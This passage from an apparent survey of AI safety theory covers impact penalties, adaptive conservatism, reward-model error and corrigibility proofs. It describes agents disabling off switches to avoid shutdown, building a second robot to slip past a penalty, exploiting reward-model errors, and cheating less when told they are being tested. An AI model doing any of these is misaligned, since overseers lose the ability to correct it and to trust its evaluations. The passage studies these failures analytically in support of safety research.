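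A third option, the stepwise baseline, compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized once for each change and has no reason to undo it later. But some of this undoing, called offsetting, is useful. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, which lets in a wind that will knock over a vase. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. They conclude that offsetting is still an unsolved problem, because the available baselines either remove all of it or also allow the harmful kind.

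### Attainable utility preservation

Reachability penalties treat every state as equally worth keeping. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposes attainable utility preservation (AUP), which instead penalises an action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals. Breaking a machine, for instance, hinders every goal that needs the machine, possibly including the goal the designers should have specified.

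The designers supply the task reward R, a do-nothing action ∅ and a list of auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N. For each of these, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible. The penalty adds up the differences between acting and doing nothing:

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The units of the auxiliary rewards are arbitrary, so AUP divides the penalty by a scale. One choice is the total the agent could still attain after doing nothing:

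Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximises

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turner and colleagues suggest interpreting it loosely as the designers' estimate of how badly they may have misspecified R.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary rewards and, after doing nothing, could still collect 10 units of the first and 5 of the second. If it pushes a crate into a corner, it could collect only 4 of the first but 6 of the second. The penalty is 6 + 1 = 7 and the scale is 15, so at λ = 0.67 the agent loses about 0.31 units of task reward for the push.

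The gain of one unit adds to the penalty, as does the loss of six, whereas relative reachability counts only losses. Gains are included, even though this discourages an agent from becoming more capable, because a penalty on losses alone would not deter it from hiding in the factory to avoid shutdown. An agent that avoids an imminent shutdown keeps its ability to pursue nearly every goal, so compared with being off it has only gained.

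### What random goals achieved

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grid worlds, each with a tempting side effect. By default they used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each of which gave every state a random value between 0 and 1. They didn't choose these rewards to match the side effects. One version of AUP learned by trial and error, and another also planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid.

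| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | AUP, trial and error | AUP with a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person who is pacing | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling the off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

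Five random goals were enough, even though they contain no information about crates or people. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal goes together with the ability to achieve many others. A follow-up by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used a single random reward function in much larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells turn on and off according to simple rules. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

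The failure with the off switch shows how much the method depends on foresight. In that world, the agent is shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. Comparing "disable it now" with "do nothing now" shows almost no difference at the first step, because an agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch at the next step. With a single auxiliary reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, and a discount factor of 0.996, the measured difference is 1, while the true difference between staying on and being off is 250. The planning agent passed because it simulated doing nothing for several steps and so predicted the shutdown.

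*Conservative Agency* proves that, under standard conditions, the agent's estimates of its AUP values converge. The theorem does not limit side effects, and the estimates could converge to the values of a harmful policy. The evidence that AUP is safe is therefore experimental, although a later corrigibility proof includes AUP as one of its five utility functions.

### What AUP leaves to its designers

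A designer who uses AUP does not have to write down human values, but must supply a harmless default, suitable auxiliary goals and accurate estimates of what the agent could attain. Each of these can bring back part of the original problem.

Doing nothing is a good default for a cleaning robot, but an agent driving on a highway would crash if it did nothing. A penalty for deviating from that default would push the agent towards the crash. Lindner and colleagues consider it an open problem to design safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control. Experts can sometimes write a safe fallback policy by hand, but this takes time and isn't always feasible.

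Choosing auxiliary goals involves judgments about what matters. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. It picks the reaction that releases the least waste, even if most of that waste is toxic, over one that releases more waste but only harmless oxygen. No value of λ fixes this, because the penalty doesn't distinguish poison from oxygen. Naiff and Goel cite a more extreme case, in which an AI calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and that this will significantly alter the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone on Earth would displace a trivial amount of mass in comparison. Victoria Krakovna, who wrote the relative reachability paper with colleagues, said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that an impact measure probably can't be both useful and independent of human values. The results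 with random goals don't refute her, since a grid world has few states and its designers included nearly everything that can happen in it because it matters.

The estimates come from the agent's own model of the world, which is never complete. Improving the model can create another problem, because an agent that can predict how its movements will alter next month's weather will find that every action has a huge impact. A strong enough penalty will then stop it from acting at all. Naiff and Goel also warn that an agent may have an incentive to distort its model until its actions look harmless. They found little research on either problem.

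Finally, someone has to choose λ. In the grid worlds, no AUP agent ended an episode by reaching its goal at any λ above 1. Ending the episode makes every auxiliary goal unattainable, so the penalty equals the scale and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. The obvious procedure of starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful can fail, because the range of weights that are both safe and useful can be very narrow. A single reduction may then take the agent from doing nothing to doing harm, and people may not notice the harm if it takes a long time to appear.

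### A second robot

Even with a safe default and perfect estimates, AUP has a loophole, because it measures what the agent itself could do. *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a robot that earns its reward by pressing a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. The corridor has alcoves, and any robot that enters one permanently gains the power to teleport. To prevent this, the designers add one auxiliary reward for standing on a red button, which the robot can reach only by teleporting. The auxiliary reward the robot could attain depends on its distance from the nearest alcove.

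The robot starts two moves from an alcove. AUP penalises both a step closer, which would raise the attainable value, and a step away, which would lower it. With a large enough λ, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from some alcove, and presses the blue button without becoming powerful, so the penalty works as intended so far.

Now suppose the robot can build a second robot from nearby materials. It can do this without changing its own distance from the alcove, so building incurs no penalty. Nor does standing still afterwards, since that is the baseline action. The second robot then walks into the alcove, teleports to the blue button and presses it. If the first robot has to be there itself, the second can carry it. The scheme is worthwhile whenever walking would take at least three turns longer than building.

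Even if designers made standing still impossible, the second robot could keep the measurement constant in other ways. For example, it could commit to taking the first robot to the red button two turns after any request. The first robot would then remain exactly two turns from its auxiliary goal, even though it never makes the request.

Naiff and Goel distinguish penalties on gains in the agent's own abilities from penalties on losses. The agent can bypass the first kind, such as AUP's, in this way. It can't directly bypass the second kind, such as relative reachability, but that kind doesn't stop it from gaining power, and a powerful agent can make large changes while keeping its options open. The stepwise baseline adds another weakness. Once the first robot stands still, each comparison is between doing nothing and doing nothing, so the penalty is zero whatever the second robot does. Measures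 defined on the world alone avoid the problem, because a change counts the same whichever robot causes it. One proposal tracks billions of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, though the designers have to choose which facts to include.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but changes its two most demanding parts. It replaces attainable values with ordinary scores and lets the weight change while the system runs.

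In each state s, a main agent gives every available action a a utility score U(s, a). Several evaluators, which can be weaker AI models or simple rules, score the same actions. One of the actions, a₀, is the baseline. The penalty is the total difference between the evaluators' scores for an action and their scores for the baseline:

Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The system carries out the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), with ties going to the baseline. It then observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, which records how bad the result was, and updates the weight:

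λ ← λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the average loss the designers are willing to accept and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005. Nineteen harmless steps therefore cancel one harmful step, so an agent that does harm whenever the weight is low will do so about once in 20 steps. The rule steers the average loss towards α, and it keeps lowering the weight until the loss reaches that level.

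The theorem has three main premises:

1. The baseline action never causes any loss.
2. Every other available action has a positive penalty in every state.
3. The system observes the exact loss after each step.

It also assumes finitely many states and actions. Together with the second premise, this ensures that there is a threshold λ̄ above which the penalty outweighs any gain in utility and the system always takes the baseline action. If the starting weight λ₀ is at most λ̄ + η, then after n steps

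average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

The proof is short. When the weight is above the threshold λ̄, the system takes the baseline action, so the loss is zero and the weight can't rise. No single step raises the weight by more than η, so it never exceeds λ̄ + η. After n steps the weight equals λ₀ + η × (total loss − αn), so this limit on the weight also limits the total loss.

With a target of 0.05, a threshold of 5, a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the average loss over the first n steps exceeds the target by at most 51/n. The resulting bound on the average loss is vacuous for the first 53 steps because it is above 1. It is 0.56 after 100 steps and takes about 1,020 steps to fall to 0.10, which is still twice the target.

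A sharper proof wouldn't help much. Overman and Bayati construct a case with one state and two actions in which the system repeatedly takes the harmful action until the weight reaches the threshold. With the numbers above, it takes 53 harmful actions in a row. A larger step size or a higher starting weight shortens this phase, but designers who don't know the threshold can't calculate how long it will last.

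Under these assumptions, the result is strong. The bound holds for any sequence of states, even one chosen by an adversary, whereas the bound on the vase detector's errors held only for homes like those in the photographs. It also holds whatever the main agent's goals are. The theorem replaces a fixed λ, which someone had to guess, with one that adjusts to events. Overman and Bayati compared the two in a grid world where the danger rises and falls with the seasons. At nearly the same rate of harm, about 23% of steps, the adjustable λ earned a total reward of 70 and the fixed one earned 62.

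### Weak evaluators and unseen losses

The second premise is that at least one evaluator scores a harmful action differently from the baseline. The evaluators don't have to agree on what is good, or even score the harmful action lower than a harmless one. But if they all score it the same as the baseline, the penalty is zero and can't deter the action, however heavily it is weighted.

The threshold is high when the difference is small. Let κ be the smallest penalty on any harmful action and B the largest advantage in utility that any action has over the baseline. Overman and Bayati prove that a weight of B/κ is enough to rule out every harmful action. This version doesn't require a positive penalty on harmless actions. If B is 10 and κ is 2, the sufficient weight is 5, as in the example. If weaker evaluators reduce κ to 0.5, the sufficient weight rises to 20, and the excess then takes about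 4,020 steps to fall to 0.05.

Errors in the scores have a similar effect. If each evaluator's error is bounded and the bounds add up to σ, the errors can reduce the margin κ by up to 2σ. With an ideal margin of 2, a total error of 0.75 can again leave only 0.5. At a total error of 1, the margin may vanish, and this argument then gives no threshold. As long as some margin remains, weak evaluators don't change the long-run target, but they make the system slower to reach it and less useful on the way. This is because a high weight also suppresses harmless actions that happen to get unusual scores.

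The third premise can be partly relaxed. If reports of losses arrive up to D steps late, the bound grows by D/n, so a delay of 50 steps adds about 0.05 after 1,020 steps. But a system in daily use could not wait for reports of harm that takes years to appear. Random errors in the reports add a term that shrinks as n grows, if they average to zero. Systematic errors are worse. If a monitor misses half of all harmful actions, the system will hold the observed rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%, and its records will not show the difference.

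Safety depends mostly on the first premise, that the baseline is safe. If standing still causes an average loss of 0.1 per step and the target is 0.05, the penalty's weight grows without limit, the system ends up standing still, and the loss stays at 0.1. The premise simplifies the problem for a cleaning robot, since engineers can check that a motionless robot is harmless far more easily than they can check everything it might do while moving. For the car on the highway, a safe baseline would have to be a policy that can stop the car safely from any situation, and finding one is a large part of the problem of safe driving.

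### A test in text games

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures in which players can often get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting someone. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each option was. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as evaluators, each concerned with one topic, such as honesty or physical and emotional harm. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, ten runs of 100 steps gave these averages:

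| Setting | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

Overman and Bayati attribute the overshoot at the 5% target to the short runs, which fits the formula. In a second game, *Pendragon Rising*, the same target gave 6.1% violations, compared with 30% without a penalty, and the reward fell from 435 to 316. Weak evaluators restrained a stronger model in both games, but this reduced the reward, noticeably so at the strictest target.

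The test provides little evidence about the first premise, however. These games have no "do nothing" option, so the baseline was the option with the fewest violations, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in separate queries. The loss was the number of violations above that minimum, which gave the baseline zero loss by definition. Even when every option in a scene involves a killing, the least bad one counts as harmless. This is a fair way to score a game that forces a choice, but a system that could reliably count each option's violations before acting could avoid them without the penalty. The experiment shows that the weight adjusts as predicted when somebody has already solved the problem of recognising harm.

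Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the true loss is often known only occasionally, or comes from a judge that makes mistakes, and that a harmless baseline is hard to find in some fields. They also say the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. One catastrophe in 1,000 steps is an average loss of 0.001, one-fiftieth of a 5% target. The rule would raise the weight by 0.095 after the catastrophe, which would not help if the catastrophe ended the process.

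A target of zero doesn't solve this, because in the worked example it would still allow about 50 harmful actions before the weight reached the threshold. Starting the weight at the threshold would prevent them, but with a target of zero the weight would never fall, and the system would take the baseline action forever. For catastrophes, Overman and Bayati recommend also monitoring individual actions, which requires a monitor that can recognise a catastrophic action before the system carries it out.

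## Learning theory and the gap between average and worst-case error

Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty needs a monitor that detects harm. In practice the monitor would probably be a trained model, and its makers would know its accuracy only from a sample of cases. Learning theory is the mathematical study of what a sample establishes about cases outside it. Most of its guarantees limit the average error, but safety arguments often need a limit on the error in every situation, which is much harder to get.

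### What a PAC guarantee promises

The standard guarantee in learning theory is called probably approximately correct, or PAC. A learner receives examples drawn independently from some distribution D and picks a rule from a given list. A loss function scores the rule's mistakes. PAC guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's expected loss on new examples from D is within ε of the lowest on the list. "Approximately" refers to ε, and "probably" refers to δ, the chance that the sample was misleading.

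Suppose the makers of the vase robot have a million candidate detectors, at least one of which never errs. They pick any detector that makes no mistakes on m photographs. A detector whose true error rate is above ε passes this test with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). At most a million detectors are that bad, so the chance that any of them passes is below

10⁶ × e^(−εm)

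For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, this drops to 5% at about 16,800 photographs. A single detector chosen before the test would need only about 3,000, so choosing among a million requires about 13,800 more.

The calculation uses no facts about vases or neural networks, which is why PAC guarantees are so general. But it assumes that the robot's future kitchens come from the same distribution as the photographs. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector trained and tested on cows in grassy fields. The detector may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. Missing it doesn't violate the PAC guarantee, which covers only grassy fields.

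### What a small average leaves open

A reward model is a network that predicts how highly people would rate an action or answer. Suppose its mean-squared error is 0.0001, so its typical error is about 0.01. A situation with probability p and error e contributes p × e² to the mean-squared error, so e can be at most √(0.0001/p).

| Probability of the situation | Largest error the average allows |
|---|---|
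| 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | 10 |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 |

A reward model could be exactly right except in one situation in a million, where it is wrong by 10, and still have a mean-squared error of 0.0001. If scores run only from 0 to 10, that is the largest possible error, so a bound of 10 rules out nothing. For a situation that never occurs in the training distribution, the average sets no limit on the model's error.

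Random testing is a poor way to find such a situation. Ten thousand tests miss it 99% of the time, and a million tests still miss it 37% of the time.

Real networks do have errors of this shape. Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022), in *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, trained a network on 1,000 samples of a wavy curve. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, about 68 times as big. They also prove that no learning method can avoid this in general. Suppose the target is itself a network with 15 inputs, seven layers of at most 45 units and coefficients no larger than 2. To guarantee an error below 1/1024 everywhere, a learner needs at least

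2¹⁵ × 2¹⁰⁵ × 45⁷⁵ ≈ 10¹⁶⁰

samples, far more than there are atoms in the universe, even if it can choose where to sample. For a small average error, the number grows only polynomially with the number of inputs. The difference arises because a small network can represent a function that is flat almost everywhere with one narrow spike, and there are too many places where the spike could be.

The result applies when nothing is known about the target except the size of the network. When more is known, a few samples can be enough for a uniform bound. For instance, m samples exactly determine a polynomial in one variable if its degree is below m. Nobody has a comparably exact description of human preferences. So when a theorem assumes a uniform error bound, as one corrigibility proof does for five learned utility functions, training data alone can't establish that the bound holds.

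### Why an optimiser finds the rare error

If a model only makes predictions, its users may be able to tolerate a large error once in a million cases. The danger is greater when another system uses the predictions to choose actions, because its choices change which situations come up.

One example is best-of-N, a widely used method in which a language model writes N answers to a question and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. Suppose ordinary answers are worth between 0 and 9 and the reward model scores them all correctly, but one answer in a million is worthless and gets a score of 10. Best-of-N returns the worthless answer whenever it is among the N. The chance of this is 0.01% for N = 100, 9.5% for N = 100,000 and 63% for N = 1,000,000. A search through all possible answers would return it every time. The reward model's mean-squared error on the language model's own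 answers is 0.0001 in all of these cases.

How much harm an error can do depends on how far the optimiser moves away from the original distribution. One measure is the coverage coefficient C. For each answer that the new policy gives, divide its probability under the new policy by its probability under the original one, then average these ratios over the new policy's answers. A standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) then gives

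average error under the new policy ≤ √(C × mean-squared error)

A policy that always gives the one-in-a-million answer has a C of one million, so the limit is √(1,000,000 × 0.0001) = 10, exactly the error in the example. If a policy makes no answer more than 100 times as likely as before, C is at most 100 and its average error is at most 0.1.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that no clever selection method can escape this dependence. They measure regret, the difference in true reward between a better policy and the answers a method actually selects. For any method that samples answers and consults a reward model, they construct a case in which the regret is at least

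¼ × √(C × mean-squared error)

where C now describes the better policy. With a mean-squared error of 0.0001 and a C of one million, the regret is at least 2.5, if rewards can range that far. More computing power doesn't help. The method can't tell whether a rare answer with a high score is brilliant or a glitch, so it risks a loss whether it trusts the score or ignores it.

Best-of-N can also get worse as N grows. Huang and colleagues bound its regret, up to a constant factor, by the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as N grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second, √(N × mean-squared error), grows with N. With a mean-squared error of 0.0001, it rises from 0.1 at N = 100 to 1 at N = 10,000. In the worst cases they construct, regret grows at about the same rate as this second term. In an experiment with school maths problems, accuracy also rose at first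 and then fell as N increased.

The same paper shows that a low average error is enough if the original model gives good answers reasonably often and the selection method discounts high scores on answers that model rarely gives. Huang and colleagues designed a method that penalises departures from the original model. Its regret is at most a constant times √(C × mean-squared error), and this bound holds however large N becomes. To get the best bound, designers have to tune the penalty to C and the reward model's error, but they may not know either value.

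The choice of error measure also matters. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that multiplying every score by ten raises the mean-squared error but doesn't change which answer best-of-N picks. The paper instead compares answers in pairs and finds best-of-N optimal by this standard, though it still adds a penalty to limit exploitation of reward errors.

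An agent that acts over many steps has more ways to reach unfamiliar states. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) simulates traffic in which a few self-driving cars regulate the flow. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives the way people usually do. When trained to maximise average speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway ran freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

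They prove a lower bound on the true improvement over a base policy such as ordinary driving. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure improvements in standard deviations. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Here χ² is C − 1, calculated over all the states and actions that the agent encounters. If r is 0.9, the proxy has improved by 2, and χ² is 4, then the true reward has improved by at least 1.25. If χ² is instead 100, with the same r and proxy improvement, the bound allows the true reward to fall by as much as 2.6.

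In the traffic simulation, the true reward (in thousands) was −2.28 for the base policy, −57.38 for the policy that optimised speed without a penalty, and −1.15 for the policy with a penalty on χ². However, the last figure is for the best of several penalty weights, and finding that weight required the true reward. Outside a simulation, designers would also have to estimate r, which again means judging the true reward on a sample of ordinary behaviour, though this is much easier than judging it everywhere.

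### Requirements as examples

PAC guarantees take the loss and the distribution as given, and either can omit something that people care about. Suppose a car learns by imitating human drivers, and one moment in 100,000 involves a hazard. Model A's loss is 0.00002 lower than model B's on ordinary roads and 1 higher in hazards. A's average loss is still about 0.00001 lower, so training favours the more dangerous model.

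Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's answer, called Aligned-PAC, is to replace the single objective with a large population of requirements. Each requirement is a triple (ℓ, D, τ) of a loss function, a distribution of examples and a threshold for acceptable loss. One requirement for the car might count collisions, draw its examples only from hazards, and set the threshold at 0.001. If T is the distribution from which requirements come, the aim is to find a model h with a low value of

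Pr over (ℓ, D, τ) from T [ average of ℓ(h, x) over x from D > τ ]

which is the probability that h violates a randomly drawn requirement. Being far below one threshold doesn't make up for exceeding another, so smoother driving on empty roads can't compensate for collisions. The rarity of hazards in traffic no longer matters either, because they have their own distribution. This is stricter than one overall average and far less demanding than a uniform bound.

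Developers can train on only some of the requirements, so they need to know whether success carries over to the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each requirement by the square of the amount by which the loss exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. A loss of 0.4 against a threshold of 0.1 scores 0.09. The misalignment gap is the average score over the whole population of requirements minus the average score over the training requirements. A gap near zero is reassuring only if the training score is also low, since a model that misses every requirement by the same amount also has no gap.

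Their Theorem 1 gives a number of tests that is enough to estimate the gap to within ε with probability 1 − δ, when losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1:

N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² requirements, with k = 1/ε examples for each

For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, N is 3,506 and k is 10, both rounded up. The testers draw 3,506 fresh requirements from T and another 3,506, with replacement, from the training list. They use ten new examples for each draw, or 70,120 in total.

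The proof divides the permitted error of 0.1 into four equal parts. Each of the two averages can be off by 0.025 because the testers saw only 3,506 draws, and by another 0.025 because they judged each requirement on only ten examples. Using so few examples makes violations look worse than they are. If a model's loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is 0.5, the model meets the requirement exactly, but its measured violation score on ten examples averages 0.0125.

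An accuracy of 0.1 is coarse on this scale. A model that meets every training requirement but exceeds the threshold by 0.5 on 40% of the population has a gap of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1, and the estimator could return zero. An accuracy of 0.01 would take about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. With a more elaborate estimator, the number of examples grows as 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that 1/ε² is the best possible rate.

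They also offer a pass/fail test that takes less work and ignores violations smaller than a margin γ. The testers draw requirements at random, try each on a batch of examples, and accept the model only if it passes all of them. With γ = 0.1, 600 requirements and 35 examples for each are enough to ensure that a model that exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on over 1% of the population passes with probability at most 5%.

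With a margin of γ = 0.1, a car that is allowed to collide in at most 0.1% of hazards could collide in 10% of them without counting as a violation. Reducing γ to 0.001 would raise the number of examples per requirement from 35 to about 347,000, although a test designed for rare events would need fewer.

These guarantees apply to a model that developers stopped changing before the test. If they use its failures to improve it, they need new requirements to test the new version.

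Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe a method that repeatedly trains a model, gives more weight to the requirements the model violates, and finally mixes all the models at random. The mixture provably meets every training requirement if some single model could meet practically all requirements by a margin, and if training comes close to the best result for every set of weights. With 1,000 requirements, a margin of 0.1, perfect training and 95% confidence, the theorem requires training about 31,700 models, one per round. The theorem doesn't cover unseen requirements, and the main question the paper leaves open is how many requirements a model must train on before it will meet unseen ones.

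### Sampling what people want

Aligned-PAC takes the distribution T as given, and that assumption now contains much of the alignment problem. A company can photograph kitchens at random, but there is no comparable collection of human wants to sample. Somebody has to write the requirements or build a generator for them, and the guarantees apply to what people want only if T represents it. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge this when they write, "All of our guarantees are relative to the chosen proxy distribution," using "proxy" to mean a requirement. They say that their framework doesn't fully solve alignment and that choosing requirements that faithfully capture people's intentions is still an open challenge.

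T has to contain the right requirements and weight them correctly. A thousand near-duplicates about polite wording would make a test look thorough while barely checking anything else. A test can also miss rare requirements, just as it can miss rare situations. If a requirement not to help build weapons has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under T, a test that draws 600 requirements will miss it 94% of the time. The designers can give this requirement more weight, as they did for hazards on the road, but only if they have thought of it.

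The paper proposes having an AI agent generate requirements and search for missing ones by studying where models fail. This could widen coverage, though the paper warns that the generator and the model under test may share blind spots. A generator that adapts to the model's failures also breaks the assumption that the distribution is fixed.

In return, developers get a test they can run. Suppose a team has 1,000 requirements, drawn independently from T, and trains on 800 and withholds 200. If the model meets the 800 but fails many of the 200, it has learned to satisfy only the requirements it trained on, and the team finds out before release. An ordinary test on new examples of the 800 training requirements could miss this failure. If the model passes all 200, with 35 examples for each, the team can say with 95% confidence that it violates at most about 3% of the requirements in T by more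 than 0.1.

The test is better at showing that a model is bad than that it is good, because the same people wrote all 1,000 requirements, and any concern that none of them had is missing from both parts.

### Systems that recognise a test

The theorems also assume that the test examples for a requirement come from the situations the requirement covers. This assumption is unsafe for models that can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested how well 12 language models could classify transcripts as tests or real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%.

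A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour, and the evidence on whether models do change it is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). peralice calls these results very tentative, and they come from a single environment.

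The effect can also make a model look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use at OpenAI. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring had a large effect, whose direction depended on whether the description was correct.

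Running more of the same tests doesn't show how a model behaves in real use, because it only measures behaviour under test more precisely. Averaging results over test-like and realistic prompts doesn't show it either. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two hypothetical models. One always behaves well in tests and never does in real use, while the other behaves well half the time in both. Both score 50% on an equal mix of the two kinds of prompt.

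The remedy is to measure the difference directly and include it in the guarantee. If developers can establish that a model's loss on any requirement is at most b higher in real use than in tests, the pass/fail test still works, but with a margin of γ + b instead of γ. In peralice's experiment, the run without the benchmark line more closely resembles real use, which would make b at least 0.27. A model that passed with a γ of 0.1 could exceed its thresholds by 0.37 in use, which is too much for most purposes.

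To estimate b, developers need comparable cases from real use. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track this difference. But some tasks have no comparable cases. Vishwarupe and colleagues point out that many scenarios testers invent to provoke misbehaviour exist only as tests, and they class any claim about real use in those scenarios as undetermined.

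## A corrigibility proof built on five learned utility functions

Soares and colleagues were looking for a single utility function under which an agent neither blocks its off switch nor presses it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead adds up five utility functions and bounds how often an agent that has learned them imperfectly will misbehave. The abstract describes the permitted error as a mean-squared error, which developers can estimate from a sample, but the theorems assume a limit on the error in every possible situation.

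The first version, from July 2025, calls the design implementable. A November 2025 revision, published in workshop proceedings in February 2026, calls it "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game" and adds that it isn't a turn-key solution for current language models. The three main theorems have the same conditions and bounds in both versions.

### Five heads and their weights

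The setting is Garber and colleagues' off-switch game, in a version where the assistant can send the human messages. Five separate scoring functions, called utility heads, rate what happens in each round:

| Head | Score |
|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for proposing and waiting, −1 for acting unasked or shutting itself off |
| U₂, switch access | Minus the change in the probability that the off switch works, compared with doing nothing |
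| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every sentence in its messages is true, −1 otherwise |
| U₄, low impact | Minus the average change in a list of auxiliary measures, compared with doing nothing |
| U₅, task | The value of the outcome to the human, between −B and B |

U₄ adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that is uncertain about the state of the world. Its auxiliary measures can include whether someone could still turn the agent off and whether the agent's heads and weights are unchanged.

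The agent maximises the weighted sum

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

with weights that decrease from α₁ to α₅. The aim is a lexicographic order, in which no gain on a lower head can make up for a loss on a higher one, just as no later letter can move a word that starts with B ahead of one that starts with A. To achieve this, the weights must satisfy three conditions, which Nayebi calls weight gaps:

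1. α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
2. α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
3. α₄ > 2Bα₅/c

Here c is the size of the smallest nonzero penalty that U₄ can impose. The weights 2, 1.02, 1.01, 1 and 0.001 satisfy all three conditions when B and c are both 1. These numbers and the calculations below that use them are not Nayebi's.

### Why the agent waits

By Theorem 1, every optimal policy for a single round waits for approval, leaves the switch working, sends only true messages, has no measured impact, and pursues the task as well as it can within those limits. The proof shows that correcting a policy that breaks one of these rules raises its score.

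Suppose that a policy sometimes acts unasked. If it waits instead, U₁ rises from −1 to +1, which adds 2α₁ = 4 to the total. In the worst case, the other heads lose 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ = 3.022. The correction therefore gains at least

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 0.978

so the original policy was not optimal. Replacing a lie with a true sentence, or with silence, gains at least Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ = 1.018. Removing a side effect gains at least Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅ = 0.998. The three weight gaps are simply the conditions that make these margins positive.

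Deference follows almost by construction, because the top head rewards waiting and has enough weight to override everything below it. The theorem still has content because it depends on what designers choose to reward rather than on human rationality, which they can't control. As Nayebi emphasised in a talk in January 2026, the result holds whatever the human does. This robot waits even if the human is a toddler, whereas the robot in the original off-switch game bypasses people who make too many mistakes.

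If the assistant can't send messages, waiting for everyone lowers the average payoff. In the game with legacy and modern code, it falls from 7/4 to 1.

The truthfulness head penalizes honest mistakes as lies, because a sentence counts as true only if it matches the actual state of the world, which the assistant can't fully observe. With the weights above, a false sentence lowers utility by 2.02, while saying it can add at most 0.002 through the task reward. The assistant will therefore keep quiet unless it is at least 99.9% sure, even where a tentative warning would be useful.

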